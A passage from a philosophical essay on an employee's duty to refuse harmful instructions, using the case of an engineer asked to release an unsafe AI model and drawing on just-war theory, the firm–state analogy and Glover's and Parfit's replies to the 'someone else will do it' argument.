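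McMahan had already rejected this kind of argument in 2004. He wrote that some acts are too objectionable for any institution to make permissible, and that officials certainly may not execute a person they know to be innocent. Estlund answers that McMahan must either say that jailers should ignore jury verdicts too, or explain why only execution is different.

If the comparison with firms holds, the engineer should ask whether anyone at her company has properly considered safety. If a competent team tested the model, listened to objections and judged the risk acceptable, her position resembles Jason's. If the marketing department chose the release date and nobody else assessed the risk, the procedure is no better than the popularity vote. The instruction about the report is worse because, like an order to hide evidence from the jury, it damages the procedure that would justify obedience.

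### Victims outside the authority

Renzo (2025), in *Fighting Unjust Wars*, finds a difference between the jailer and the soldier that has nothing to do with how severe death is. The jailer and his prisoner live under the same court. If citizens have a duty to accept the decisions of legitimate institutions, even mistaken ones, then the prisoner himself may have to bear the cost of the mistake. But when state A attacks state B in error, the people of B never owed A any obedience. A's soldiers can cite A's careful procedures, and these give nobody in B a duty to put up with being killed. (Hobbes would have let the prisoner resist, but even he thought that the prisoner had authorised the sentence, which nobody in B has done.)

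Renzo makes the same point about a state that orders its citizens to dispose of toxic waste in a way that injures the people of another state. A company can also give orders that injure outsiders. A payroll clerk who processes an unfair bonus cut is like the jailer, because the colleague who loses the money agreed to let managers decide on bonuses. The people who would take the lethal dose are like the people of the other state. They may have accepted the product's terms of use, but this didn't give the company authority to decide whether they live.

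Despite this, Renzo doesn't conclude that soldiers must refuse every unjust war. His account, which he first set out in *Political Authority and Unjust Wars* (2018), works like this:

1. When a legitimate state orders its soldiers to fight and honestly believes that the war is just, they acquire a duty to obey, though other duties can outweigh it.
2. The order creates a presumption that they will leave the reasons against the war out of their deliberation.
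3. A soldier can set the presumption aside if he is justified in believing that the state has made a mistake and is sufficiently confident about it.
4. He must then weigh his duty to obey against his duty not to help kill innocent people, and the second will nearly always win.
5. If he doesn't reach that level of confidence, he must obey.

This comes close to Vitoria's distinction between doubt and conviction. But Vitoria told soldiers to follow their consciences even when they were wrong, while Renzo asks for a justified belief.

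Estlund (2025), in *The Weight of Authority in War*, objects that the test ignores how bad the wrong would be. If obeying would help to bring about the collapse of civilisation and little would be lost by refusing, it seems absurd to tell a soldier to obey because he isn't quite confident enough. Renzo replies that soldiers should examine an order more carefully when the stakes are higher. He adds that refusing can also be disastrous, because some wars might be necessary to *prevent* such a collapse, and a state couldn't fight those wars if it couldn't count on its soldiers. This reply is reasonable for war but much weaker for a company, because if the engineer wrongly holds back a safe model for a month, the usual result is only a delay for customers.

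The people of B might also ask why they should die so that A can count on its soldiers. Renzo thinks obeying a legitimate state is generally the most reliable way for people to fulfil their duties of justice, so he could say that soldiers who obey will do less injustice overall. That is plausible only if the state gives proper weight to foreigners' rights. An employee would likewise need evidence that her company gives proper weight to people outside it.

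On Renzo's view, the duty to obey also depends on the state's good faith. A state that knowingly orders a serious injustice creates no duty to obey, just as nobody can bind himself by knowingly promising to do serious wrong. But a promise made in ignorance can still bind. Someone who promises to turn on a friend's garden irrigation has a duty to do it, though that duty is outweighed if he learns that the switch would electrocute the neighbour.

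The engineer promised to take direction before she knew about the lethal answers. As long as her manager honestly believes that the model is safe, Renzo could say that her promise still counts for something, though the users' safety counts for far more. Once she has shown her manager the conversation and he has understood it, he is no longer making an honest mistake, and his instruction has no force if he repeats it. Estlund likewise limits his recent defence of obedience to cases where the authority has already considered the soldier's evidence. Both accounts give her a reason to tell her manager what she knows before she refuses.

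In *Soldiers and Moral Tragedy*, Kutz (2025) rejects ranking the two duties. He thinks the soldier faces a tragic choice and does wrong either way. This would explain why a soldier who fought in good faith should feel regret when he learns that the war was unjust, and why his victims could forgive him. Renzo answers that regret doesn't require wrongdoing, since a lorry driver who kills someone through no fault of his own will feel it too.

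He also proposes testing whether a dilemma is real by asking whether each side would have a legitimate complaint if the decision went against it. If a soldier refuses to fight in a war that he has good reason to think unjust, his fellow citizens can't fairly complain that he should have killed innocent people for them. Similarly, the engineer's colleagues might be annoyed about a missed deadline, but they couldn't fairly claim that she should have released a deadly product to meet it.

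### Criminal orders

International law requires soldiers to refuse some orders, but far fewer than McMahan would. The charter of the Nuremberg tribunal, which tried Nazi leaders after the Second World War, ruled out superior orders as a defence but let judges treat them as a reason for a lighter sentence. Estlund's argument wouldn't have helped the defendants either, because nobody in Nazi Germany was properly considering whether the war was just.

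According to the International Committee of the Red Cross, every combatant now has a duty under customary law to disobey a manifestly unlawful order. Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court, allows a subordinate accused of a war crime to use following orders as a defence only if they had a legal obligation to obey, they didn't know the order was unlawful, and the order wasn't manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful.

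In 1973 the US Court of Military Appeals applied a similar standard to William Calley, an army lieutenant who took part in the massacre of Vietnamese civilians at My Lai in 1968. Calley said he had been following orders, but the court upheld his conviction because a person of ordinary sense and understanding would have known that an order to kill unarmed captives was illegal.

These rules concern how soldiers fight. The crime of aggression, which covers starting an unlawful war, applies only to people in a position to control or direct what a state does. An ordinary soldier who fights in an unjust war but follows the rules of combat commits no international crime. If McMahan is right, the soldier has a moral duty to refuse to fight, but he has no general legal duty to refuse and may go to prison if he does.

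Employees face the same gap. An instruction to falsify a bank balance is like a criminal order, while an instruction to release a dangerous product that no law forbids is more like an order to fight in an unjust war.

### A right to object for good reasons

McMahan's proposal for selective objection would close that gap for soldiers. Volunteers need it too because, as Lacuna points out, soldiers who resign can lose benefits or have to repay loans. McMahan also thinks refusals could benefit a country in the long run by discouraging leaders from starting unjust wars and prompting institutions to plan for objectors.

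Because this right depends on good reasons, somebody has to judge them. A government that has just ordered a war is a poor judge of whether the war is just. A court would be more independent, but it might be reluctant to rule while the fighting continues. Finding that one soldier had good reason to think the war unjust would also be awkward, because it would give every other soldier with the same evidence a reason to refuse. Exempting a pacifist does not raise this problem, because it implies nothing about the war.

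A company would have the same difficulty. It can let one engineer avoid military projects without admitting anything about them, but it can't easily accept that she was right about the lethal doses and then release the model. A standard of reasonable belief makes this easier, because a tribunal could find that her evidence justified her refusal without deciding whether the model was dangerous. New York's section 740 already uses such a standard, though a court normally applies it only after the employer has retaliated.

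A right of this kind for employees could have three parts:

- The employee would have to show evidence that following the instruction could seriously harm people who hadn't agreed to the risk. Sincerity wouldn't be enough, but she wouldn't have to prove that the harm would happen.
- The company couldn't dismiss or demote her for that refusal, even if her belief was reasonable and turned out to be wrong. She would still have to do the rest of her job.
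- The company would have to refer her objection to someone who could stop the work and who hadn't given the instruction. Moving her to another team wouldn't settle it.

Her manager should hear the reasons first but shouldn't make the final decision about his own instruction. A senior safety officer is a better judge, but works for the same company and may have approved the same schedule. An employment tribunal is independent, but it may take months and its members probably know little about containing AI models. A standing panel of outside experts could give an opinion within days, if the law let employees show it confidential test results. A tribunal could use that opinion if the company dismissed her anyway. The company would have to delay the training run while the panel considered it.

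Brownlee reads the proposal as also giving soldiers a legal duty to refuse. Such a duty would go too far for employees, because a junior engineer who misjudged an unclear risk could face a penalty for obeying. The rules on criminal orders suggest a more moderate arrangement, in which the law protects every reasonable refusal but punishes obedience only when the wrong was manifest.

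## Where an employer is unlike a state

A company isn't a government, so the engineer's manager might say that rules for princes and soldiers don't apply to him. He would be rejecting the firm–state analogy, the claim that managers govern workers much as states govern subjects, so similar standards apply to both.

Most writing on the analogy concerns workplace democracy. The political scientist Robert Dahl argued in 1985 that if democracy is justified in the state, it must also be justified in business. The philosopher Iñigo González-Ricoy gives that kind of argument a qualified defence in *Firms, States, and Democracy* (2014). Both writers ask who should run a firm, not when an employee must refuse an instruction. The applications to refusal and to the engineer below are inferences from their arguments, and Dahl and González-Ricoy might not accept them.

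Rejecting the analogy between employers and states doesn't necessarily help the manager. In 1972 the economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz denied that firms have any authority at all. They compared telling an employee to type a letter to telling a grocer to sell you a tin of tuna, since either side can end the relationship at any time. But a customer's request doesn't oblige a grocer to sell him anything, especially a tin the grocer knows will poison someone else. If a manager only bargains with his staff, his instructions don't bind them, and the engineer has no duty to obey that could outweigh a duty to refuse.

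In *Little Republics*, González-Ricoy (2021) examines four differences between firms and states. States can use physical force, are harder to choose or leave, have more power over people's lives, and are subject to no higher authority. He concludes that bosses should still face checks comparable to those on a legitimate state, such as the rule of law, civil liberties and accountability to the people they direct. He means only de facto authority, so even if he is right, the engineer's manager can't use the analogy to claim a state's moral right to obedience.

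### Employers as private governments

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson took the comparison furthest in *Private Government* (2017). Cetty explains in *Understanding the claims about labor markets in debates on ‘Private Government’* that Anderson asks readers to imagine a communist dictatorship that controls their work, intrudes on their private lives and never answers to them. They can leave only by moving to another dictatorship. Anderson thinks most American workers already live like this. One of her examples is Ford, which in the early twentieth century made workers' pay depend on keeping a clean home, eating an approved diet and not drinking, and sent supervisors to their houses to check.

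She calls this private government. It is "private" because the people in charge don't have to account for their decisions to the people they govern, not because it is in the private sector.

This is a good argument for a right of refusal, because an employer who can dismiss people for any reason can also dismiss them for refusing to do wrong. It gives much less direct support to a duty to refuse. Suppose the engineer's company adopted the reform Anderson likes best and gave its employees a real say in running it. They might still vote to release the model, perhaps because they own shares. The company would then govern its staff more fairly, but the people who would take the lethal dose had no vote, and releasing the model would wrong them just as much.

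### Dismissal and physical force

The philosopher Jan Narveson points out that a state, unlike a firm, can send men with guns to enforce its orders. This difference mostly affects how good an excuse the engineer would have for obeying. The Orders Project's *A Sourcebook for Advising Military Personnel* (2025) reproduces the American rules for courts-martial, under which a soldier who wilfully disobeys an officer's lawful command can get five years' confinement in peacetime and a death sentence in wartime. A soldier who refuses an order without being sure whether it is lawful risks those penalties. The engineer risks losing her job, so if she releases the model out of fear, she has a weaker excuse than a soldier who obeys out of fear.

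González-Ricoy replies that threats without force can be just as effective. In the Middle Ages, excommunication could frighten people more than a beating. Unemployment can lead to destitution and depression, and it can damage the rest of someone's career. The philosopher Robert Nozick used a threat of dismissal to illustrate coercion. On his account, one person coerces another if he credibly threatens her with something bad for doing an act and she refrains at least partly because of the threat.

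But coercion doesn't always excuse the person who gives in to it. A bank clerk who opens the safe at gunpoint has a very good excuse. If the robber had only threatened to get the clerk a bad reference, the clerk would still have been coerced in Nozick's sense, but few people would excuse him. How far the threat of dismissal excuses the engineer therefore depends on how much dismissal would harm her.

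González-Ricoy also doubts that withholding a reward is coercive, because the employee ends up no worse off than before. An engineer who releases the model to get a promotion can't say that anyone forced her.

He also replies that power may need controls even when nobody uses force. A government that issues a public apology or decides what to do with its own land isn't coercing anyone, yet citizens should still control those decisions. This supports checks on employers, but it doesn't give an employee a better excuse for obeying, since the strength of that excuse depends on how bad the threat was.

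### Leaving a firm and leaving a country

The philosopher Richard Arneson thinks the most important difference is that employment is voluntary. People can choose among employers and resign, while most never chose their country and would find it very hard to leave. If employees can easily quit, a company that treats them badly will struggle to keep them. An employee who stays also seems to have consented to the company's terms.

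The political theorists Hélène Landemore and Isabelle Ferreras defended the analogy between employers and states in 2016 against six objections, including those from consent and exit. González-Ricoy, drawing on their discussion, grants that engineers and doctors with scarce skills can change jobs easily. But some citizens can change countries easily too. The actor Gérard Depardieu could leave France after quickly getting Russian citizenship in 2013, and checks on the French government still mattered for everyone else. Many workers can't easily leave their jobs because they face high unemployment, a market with few employers, or a contract that stops them from joining a competitor.

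Critics of Anderson also point out that people give up some freedom when they join a church or a book club. Cetty answers that a job is far more central to a person's life and her ability to thrive. He adds that most arguments based on workers' freedom to quit assume full employment, which is rare.

These replies are persuasive about workers in general but less so about the engineer. If another company would hire her next month, she can't plausibly say she had to release the model. But a colleague whose work visa is tied to the firm might have to leave the country if he quit. *Migration and demos in the democratic firm* (2023) argues that states and firms are connected in ways that should change the debate about the analogy, and this kind of visa is one such connection.

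How easily someone can leave affects their excuse for obeying a harmful order much more than it affects how wrong it is to obey. González-Ricoy imagines two equally ruthless dictators, one of whom lets people emigrate freely, and he thinks this freedom does little to make that dictator's rule acceptable. Suppose each dictator orders an official to persecute a minority. Carrying out the order would be equally wrong in both countries, but the official who could have left has a weaker excuse.

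Consent doesn't change this. By staying, the engineer may accept long hours and a difficult boss, but she still can't waive the users' claims.

An employee can usually leave a company more easily than a citizen can leave a state, so she may have a duty to resign as well as refuse. People don't usually tell a citizen who objects to one unjust policy to emigrate, but they do tell employees who object to their company's conduct to resign. They have some reason to, because an employee who stays keeps selling her work to the company, and some of that work may support what she refused to do.

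So whether she has to leave depends largely on her remaining work. If she declines to release the model but then spends a month making its servers faster, she is still helping it reach people who might die. If her manager gives her a harmless project, she no longer takes part in the wrong and doesn't have to resign. The duty to refuse becomes a duty to leave only when every job open to her at the company would contribute seriously to the harm. Otherwise she may stay, and may have good reason to, because an employee who leaves can no longer object from inside. The economist Albert Hirschman called leaving "exit" and objecting "voice", and treated exit as a possible substitute for voice. Exit can replace voice when the problem is how a company treats its staff, since those who leave escape it, but here the harm falls on users, who don't benefit from the engineer taking another job.

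Employees' freedom to quit also weakens the company's claim to obedience. Estlund wouldn't let the jailer in his example resign on the spot, but an at-will employee normally can. If a company defends its power by pointing out that employees are free to leave, it can hardly insist that they stay and carry out its mistaken instructions.

### Narrow authority and wide effects

Unlike an employer, a state can tax people, ban religions and decide who may marry. González-Ricoy accepts that state power can go deeper, but points out that bosses can forbid a crucifix at work, record phone calls, change schedules without notice and punish employees for what they post online after work. Employment contracts also leave much unspecified, and the manager fills in the gaps.

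This debate measures an employer's power by its effects on employees, but a duty to refuse depends more on the effects on everyone else. Those can be enormous even if the company treats its staff very well. The engineer's manager can tell her what to do only in working hours and on a few subjects, but millions of people could take advice from the model she releases. The harm from following an instruction can therefore be widespread even when the employer's authority over the employee is limited.

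An employer's instructions go further than most laws in one respect. Kolodny's *Is there an Objection to Workplace Hierarchy?* argues that bosses give workers ends to pursue, while the laws of a liberal state mainly help people pursue their own. It contrasts a dispatcher, who tells drivers where to go and when to arrive, with a traffic code, which mostly leaves motorists to choose their own destinations and helps them get there safely.

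This difference between firms and states matters for complicity, the moral responsibility for contributing to a wrong that others direct or complete. An engineer who carries out an instruction to release a model takes part in the release, whereas a motorist who stops at a red light takes no part in the government's foreign policy. In this respect the engineer is more like a soldier than an ordinary citizen, because the person in charge decides the goal and uses her work to reach it. This strengthens her duty to refuse when the goal is wrongful. Not every employee contributes so directly. A canteen cook also works for the manager's ends but contributes very little to the release.

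### What a company is for

Landemore and Ferreras also considered the objection that states are supposed to serve the common good, while firms usually aim at profit. They rejected it as a reason to leave firms undemocratic, and Ferreras's later work suggests one reply, that employees themselves dispute what their firms are for. Ferreras (2022) mentions 8,000 Amazon employees who signed a letter to shareholders in 2019, asking the company to align its strategy with the limits set out by climate scientists. In January 2021, Twitter and Facebook staff pressed their chief executives to ban the US president from their platforms.

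These disputes show that a firm's ends aren't fixed, but not that they include the common good. This makes Aquinas's argument hard to use against an employer. A king who orders something ruinous to his people defeats the purpose of his own authority, but a manager who orders the release of a deadly product may be serving the company's purpose well, at least until the company is sued.

The engineer needs another premise to argue that the order betrays the purpose of the boss's authority. One comes from the public terms on which companies operate. The state gives a corporation its legal personality and protects its shareholders from most of its debts. The usual justification for letting managers give open-ended orders is that it saves on bargaining, as Coase described, which can benefit everyone. Kolodny argues that a boss's power over workers needs an impersonal justification of this kind,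 rather than, say, the boss's wish to help his nephew. Efficient production qualifies only if it serves the public interest, which includes treating the people it affects fairly. He thinks it may be unfair, for example, to make workers risk their lives for slightly cheaper fish.

Kolodny is writing about workers' complaints, but it would be odd to count the danger to the fishermen and ignore the danger to people who eat poisoned fish. If a manager's power depends on its benefits to the public, he misuses it when he orders a release that he knows will kill members of the public.

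Even a fairly generous view of profit doesn't justify selling a model to people who don't know that it gives lethal advice. Some people hold that the economy works best when managers make as much money as the law allows and leave the public interest to the legislature, but most of them add a condition. As González-Ricoy explains, competition improves overall outcomes only in suitable markets, and it fails to do so when firms exploit customers' ignorance to sell them defective products, as they would here. González-Ricoy adds that justice limits the pursuit of efficiency anyway, which is why nobody now defends using children as chimney sweeps on the grounds that it saves money.

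A company's stated mission can also supply the premise, but less securely than the public terms, since a board can rewrite it. If the mission is vague, the manager can also say that safety requires beating a careless competitor.

The engineer doesn't strictly need either premise, because the users' rights don't depend on what the company is for. The difference in purpose between firms and states removes only one argument for her duty, and only if she can't repair that argument. It also makes it harder for the manager to ask for trust. A government that makes a mistake about a war can at least claim that it was trying to protect people, while a company can't assume that pursuing revenue protects them.

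Landemore and Ferreras list a further objection, that firms are fragile. The manager could use it to argue that a missed deadline may bankrupt the company and put everyone out of work. Colleagues' livelihoods matter when the risk to outsiders is small or uncertain, and they may give the engineer a reason to accept a faster training schedule than she would like. But nobody may save a business by knowingly selling a lethal product. States can collapse too, usually with much worse consequences, and most people still don't think states may kill innocent people whenever it would help prevent that.

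### Who has the last word

In *Workplace Democracy, Market Competition and Republican Self-Respect*, Jacob and Neuhäuser (2018) argue that the analogy between firms and states fails because states have final authority and firms don't. A democratic state gives companies their legal status and limits what they may do. Jacob and Neuhäuser see no injustice in a company exercising authority within those limits if citizens could require workplace democracy by law but choose not to. They also think that good labour laws and realistic chances to quit can protect workers from the worst abuses. McMahon defends a similar view about final authority.

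In *Firm Authority and Workplace Democracy*, González-Ricoy (2019) gives two replies. First, if justice requires something, a democratic decision not to provide it doesn't remove the requirement. Second, if a democratic national government were enough, towns wouldn't need their own elections. Elsewhere he imagines voters giving a president unlimited power for life, which may make the office legitimate but doesn't make the president's rule democratic.

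Even if the legislature had considered the question, it would only have allowed the company to release the model, without ordering the engineer to help. Similarly, a law that lets shops sell kitchen knives doesn't oblige a shop assistant to sell one to a man who has just said he will stab his wife. The engineer could give this reply if her manager used Jacob and Neuhäuser's argument to repeat that she should accept whatever the legislature allows.

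The company also has no democratic mandate of its own. Estlund's case for obeying mistaken orders depended on a sound public procedure. Directors usually answer to shareholders, and the people who will use the model elect neither. A careful safety process doesn't give the company a democratic claim to have its mistakes carried out, though its engineers should take the results seriously as evidence. Letting employees elect managers wouldn't solve this, because the people harmed would be outsiders without a vote.

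Subordinate authority can sometimes weaken the duty to refuse. Suppose a competent regulator has examined the same conversation about the lethal dose, tested the safeguards and approved the release. The engineer may still disagree, but her position would be much closer to that of Estlund's jailer. To justify refusing, she would need evidence which the regulator had missed or badly misjudged. In her actual case nobody has reviewed the release, so she has no decision to defer to.

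A higher authority may also be able to overrule a company. González-Ricoy notes that subjects of a sovereign state have no higher court to appeal to, whereas employees may have one. If the engineer can lawfully ask an agency whether the containment tests are adequate, and it can decide within a few days, she should usually do so before concluding that she must never start the training run. But if no agency has the power to decide the question, the state's final authority is of little practical use to her.

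### Danger to oneself and danger to others

The rules on refusing also differ. Soldiers must refuse manifestly unlawful orders, such as an order to kill captives. Under the US Defense Department's law-of-war manual, which The Orders Project reproduces, they don't have to check every order for doubtful points of law, and may presume that an order is lawful unless they have specific knowledge that it isn't. Danger alone doesn't make an order unlawful, so a soldier can't refuse to hold an exposed position just because he might die. Under the court-martial rules, conscience, religion and personal philosophy don't excuse disobeying a lawful order either.

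A soldier must refuse to shoot a captive but must accept a serious risk of being shot. Most American employees are in nearly the opposite position, because the OSHA rule lets them refuse to risk their own lives but doesn't protect them for refusing when only strangers are in danger.

OSHA's *Protection for Refusal to Perform Tasks* sets out some exceptions. Federal law protects a commercial driver who refuses to drive because he reasonably fears that his vehicle's condition will seriously injure him or the public. It protects seamen on similar terms. Both must first ask the employer to fix the problem. Railway and transit workers may refuse to break a federal safety rule or to authorise the use of equipment or track that presents an imminent danger.

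This makes the engineer's position look rather arbitrary. A driver who refuses to drive a lorry with failing brakes has a federal claim if he is dismissed, even if he is mainly worried about other people on the road. An engineer who refuses to release a model that will kill its users has no equivalent federal claim, although her evidence may be better.

The general pattern has a plausible explanation. Armies need people to accept danger, so a broad right to avoid it would defeat their purpose, but they don't need anyone to kill captives. Most employees never agreed to risk death, and workplace-safety law protects them from having to. It leaves the protection of outsiders mainly to product regulators, inspectors and lawsuits. This division is reasonable if someone else is actually checking for harm to outsiders. A driver in the yard may be the last person who can stop a dangerous lorry, and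 an engineer who releases a model in an industry with little advance review may be in a similar position.

The exceptions show that a right to refuse for other people's sake is compatible with ordinary employment. Haulage companies still operate even though their drivers have this right. The exceptions also show why the lack of a right to refuse is poor evidence that an employee has no duty to refuse. If Congress repealed the driver's protection, an unsafe lorry would be just as likely to kill someone, and it would still be wrong to drive it.

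A soldier who refuses an order that really is unlawful hasn't committed the offence of disobeying a lawful command. But if he is wrong about the order, he has refused "at the subordinate's peril" and a court-martial can convict him. The driver needs only a fear that a reasonable person in his position would share. This standard suits the engineer better, because engineers often have to decide before anyone can know for certain what a model will do.

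The table gives the effect of each difference on the duty to refuse, with the best reply.

| Difference | Effect on the duty to refuse | Best reply |
|---|---|---|
| Firms can't use physical force | Leaves less excuse for obeying, since dismissal is usually milder than prison | Dismissal can ruin someone with no savings or a visa tied to the job |
| Employees can leave more easily | Weakens the excuse of compulsion, and may add a duty to leave if all the remaining work supports the harm | Many can't leave easily, and staying may let them object from inside |
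| Employees consent to the job | None when the harm falls on outsiders | Consent can bind an employee to accept ordinary risks and disagreements |
| Employers have narrower authority over people's lives | Very little, since a firm with limited power over staff can still harm millions of outsiders | Narrow tasks may leave an employee knowing too little to judge the harm |
| Employers assign ends, while liberal laws mostly don't | Strengthens it, because employees contribute directly to the employer's goal | Some jobs contribute too remotely to matter |
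| A firm's purpose isn't the common good | Removes the argument that a harmful order betrays the authority's own purpose | The public terms on which firms operate, or a stated mission, can restore it |
| Firms have no democratic mandate | Strengthens it, because no public procedure supports obeying the firm's mistakes | A careful internal safety process is still evidence that an instruction is sound |
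| States have final authority over firms | Weakens it if a competent regulator has reviewed the evidence and approved | Legal silence isn't approval, and permission to release isn't an order to help |
| Firms can go bankrupt more easily than states collapse | Weakens it slightly when the risk to outsiders is small or uncertain | Saving jobs doesn't justify knowingly selling a lethal product |
| Soldiers must refuse to harm captives, while most employees may refuse only danger to themselves | None on the duty, but it leaves employees who refuse for others less protected | Drivers and seamen already have protection when they refuse to endanger the public |

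## Whether one worker's refusal makes a difference

Even if the engineer's manager stops claiming that she has to obey him, he can still make the replacement argument, which is that refusing is pointless because someone else will do the work. If she won't release the model, a colleague will do it this afternoon, and the users will get the same lethal advice. Refusing may satisfy her conscience, but if she is doing it to protect the users, she has to ask whether it will protect them.

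### The argument for staying

The philosopher Bernard Williams, in *Against Utilitarianism*, imagines a chemist called George who is in poor health, has small children and can't find work. An older chemist can get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he turns the job down, it will go to someone with no scruples who will probably push the research harder. If acts are judged only by their results, it seems George should take the job.

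People who worry about AI have the same dispute. In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, posted on the forum LessWrong, Remmelt Ellen argued that safety researchers should not work at DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. A commenter replied that whoever took the job instead would on average be less skilled and less motivated by safety. The commenter also thought that beliefs inside an organisation tend to converge, so if a company employs fewer worried people, the rest of its staff will worry less too. On this view, even ordinary engineering jobs, which make models more capable, are probably worth taking, because managers find it harder to dismiss an engineer's fears than those of a specialist employed to worry about safety.

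In its strongest form, the argument doesn't claim that the work is harmless:

1. The project is dangerous, and it would be better if nobody did it.
2. One worker's refusal is very unlikely to stop it.
3. If the project continues without her, her replacement will probably be less careful.
4. If she stays, she can make the project a little safer now, and she will still be there if enough of her colleagues later want to demand a pause.

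The people she wants to protect would then be safer if she did the work.

### A sum with invented numbers

Whether the conclusion follows depends on how likely a refusal is to stop the project and how much worse the replacement would be. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the argument and are not estimates of any real project's risk.

Suppose the training run belongs to a project that adds a 1 in 1,000 risk of disaster. If the engineer refuses, there is a 2 per cent chance that the project stops for good. Otherwise, a less careful replacement takes over and adds a further 1 in 100,000 to that risk.

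- Risk that her refusal prevents: 0.02 × 0.001 = 0.00002
- Risk that her refusal adds: 0.98 × 0.00001 = 0.0000098

Refusing helps, because it prevents about twice as much risk as it adds. But if the replacement would add a risk of 3 in 100,000, refusing would add 0.98 × 0.00003 = 0.0000294, which is more risk than it prevents.

More generally, let *R* be the risk from the project, *s* the chance that her refusal stops it, and *d* the extra risk from her replacement. Refusing reduces the total risk when *sR* is greater than (1 − *s*)*d*. With the numbers above, the two are equal when *d* is about 2 in 100,000. So a 2 per cent chance of stopping the project roughly offsets the extra risk from a replacement who would make it 2 per cent more dangerous.

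The answer therefore depends on the ratio between two small numbers, not on the size of the danger. If the project were ten times as dangerous and the replacement's carelessness also did ten times as much damage, the answer would be the same. Nobody at the company can tell whether a replacement would add 1 in 100,000 or 3 in 100,000 to the risk.

The engineer can sometimes learn more about *d* from the instruction itself. A careful person might notice a warning sign during a training run and shut the run down, or read the complaints sooner after a release. But leaving a bad result out of a report is the same omission whoever does it, so *d* is close to zero, and even a tiny chance of preventing the omission favours refusing. The replacement argument is therefore weakest when the instruction leaves no room for doing the job carefully.

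### When ten people have to refuse

One engineer may have almost no chance of stopping a project on her own, while half the team could stop it easily. Suppose the team has 20 members and the project ends if at least 10 refuse. The engineer's refusal is decisive only if exactly 9 of the other 19 refuse. If each of them refuses with probability *q*, independently of the rest, the chance of that is

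C(19,9) × *q*^9 × (1 − *q*)^10,

where C(19,9) = 92,378 is the number of ways to choose 9 people from 19. The table uses the same invented project, with a replacement who adds 3 in 100,000 if too few people refuse.

| Each colleague's chance of refusing | Chance that the engineer is decisive | Risk her refusal prevents | Risk her replacement adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00003 | 0.03 in a million | 30 in a million |
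| 0.25 | 0.02 | 20 in a million | 29 in a million |
| 0.4 | 0.15 | 146 in a million | 20 in a million |

Whether one worker's refusal reduces risk overall depends on how likely her colleagues are to refuse, even if her evidence about the project stays the same. If hardly any of them are willing to refuse, her refusal adds about a thousand times as much risk as it prevents, but if each is nearly as likely to refuse as not, it prevents about seven times as much risk as it adds.

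The formula assumes that the colleagues decide independently, but they read the same test results and talk to each other. This could make the engineer's refusal more or less likely to be decisive. Suppose the team is equally likely to be bold, with each colleague having a 0.4 chance of refusing, or timid, with each having a 0.1 chance. Each colleague then refuses a quarter of the time on average, but the engineer's chance of being decisive is about 7 per cent, compared with 2 per cent in the table. But if the others always all make the same choice, she is never decisive.

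Her own refusal may also influence them. Suppose each colleague would refuse with probability 0.3 if she complied and 0.4 if she refused. Her refusal then raises the chance that the project ends from about 3 per cent to about 33 per cent. Without that influence, it would raise it only to about 8 per cent. (If the team could agree to refuse only together, the company could no longer replace them one at a time, and much of the cost of refusing would disappear.)

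### Small differences and no difference

In *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, Glover (1975) discussed a scientist much like George, who admits that his country shouldn't research chemical weapons but points out, correctly, that someone else will do the work if he doesn't. Glover noticed that this argument would excuse a great deal, even working as a hired killer, since somebody will always take that job.

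Glover distinguished between making a small difference and making none. In his best-known example, 100 armed bandits each steal one villager's lunch. A week later they have scruples, so each bandit instead takes a single bean from each of the villagers' 100 bowls, which hold 100 beans each. Nobody can notice the loss of one bean, and every bandit goes home believing that he has harmed no one, but the villagers are as hungry as they were after the first raid. Glover concluded that when harm comes in degrees, someone who contributes a hundredth of a noticeable harm has done a hundredth of that harm.

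The same reasoning applies to small probabilities. If the disaster in the invented project would kill a million people, lowering its probability by 0.00002 saves 20 lives on average. An engineer who would never ignore 20 people in a burning building shouldn't ignore that reduction just because the probability is small.

But the bean example doesn't settle the scientist's case, because his refusal may make no difference. Glover compared cases like this to voting. A candidate who wins by a thousand votes would have won without my vote. Some people reply by asking what would happen if everyone did the same. Glover, drawing on the philosopher David Lyons, thought this didn't help, because a full description of what the scientist is doing includes the fact that an equally qualified person would take the job if he didn't. If everyone in exactly that position took the job, the results would be no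 worse.

He put more weight on side effects. The scientist could look for more useful research, which the other applicants might not bother to do. If he takes the job, colleagues who respect him may think better of weapons research. If he refuses on principle, he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite, and such acts "help to create a climate where social pressures are less". A scientist who takes the job planning to work slowly would also have to deceive his employer every day, and might find it hard to stay honest in the rest of his life.

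Williams was sceptical about this kind of influence, at least for George, whose decision hardly anyone will hear about and whose fellow chemists have probably made up their minds. The engineer is better placed to influence others, because her whole team will soon know that she has refused and some of them may be undecided.

Glover thought the scientist should accept the argument and take the job unless the side effects outweighed it. He rejected what he called the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist who said that the lie may come into the world, but not through him. Someone who avoids doing wrong himself in this way may leave other people to suffer the consequences.

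### Harm that would have happened anyway

Derek Parfit once gave another answer in *Reasons and Persons*. He described two men who shoot a third at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed him. Parfit thought the men acted wrongly because together they shortened the victim's life, even though neither man individually did. In *What We Together Do*, an unfinished draft, Parfit (1988) rejected this view. He now believed that we never need to appeal to what a group does and can instead ask what each person had reason to expect from his own act.

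His revised view fits the engineer's team well. Suppose refusing alone would do no harm, and refusing would help if enough others joined in. Then she should refuse if there is any chance that they will, because she can't make things worse and might make them better. But if refusing alone would do some damage, as it would here because of the careless replacement, she has the harder task of predicting what the others will do.

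Twenty engineers who all want to end a project could then each stay on it because the other nineteen are staying. Parfit would say that each does the best she can, given what the others do, though together they could do much better. He also pointed out that if the two gunmen had agreed beforehand to shoot, each had already acted wrongly by agreeing, because that made the other more likely to shoot. An engineer may likewise do more harm by agreeing to a release plan in a meeting than by carrying out the release a week later.

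A person can cause a harm without making a difference to it. Petersson (2004), in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, discusses another of Parfit's examples, in which one person has done something that will kill the victim within minutes and a second person shoots him first. The second person causes the death, although the victim would soon have died anyway. Katz makes a similar claim about shoppers, whose purchases can contribute to a company's wrongdoing without changing how much wrong the company does. If the engineer releases the model at noon, she is the one who exposes the users to it, even if a colleague would have released it at one o'clock.

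Each person owes it to the users not to poison them. A hired killer wrongs his victim even if a second killer was waiting outside. So the argument that someone else would release the model anyway doesn't cancel the engineer's duty not to release it, though it might cancel a reason to avoid a small and uncertain risk.

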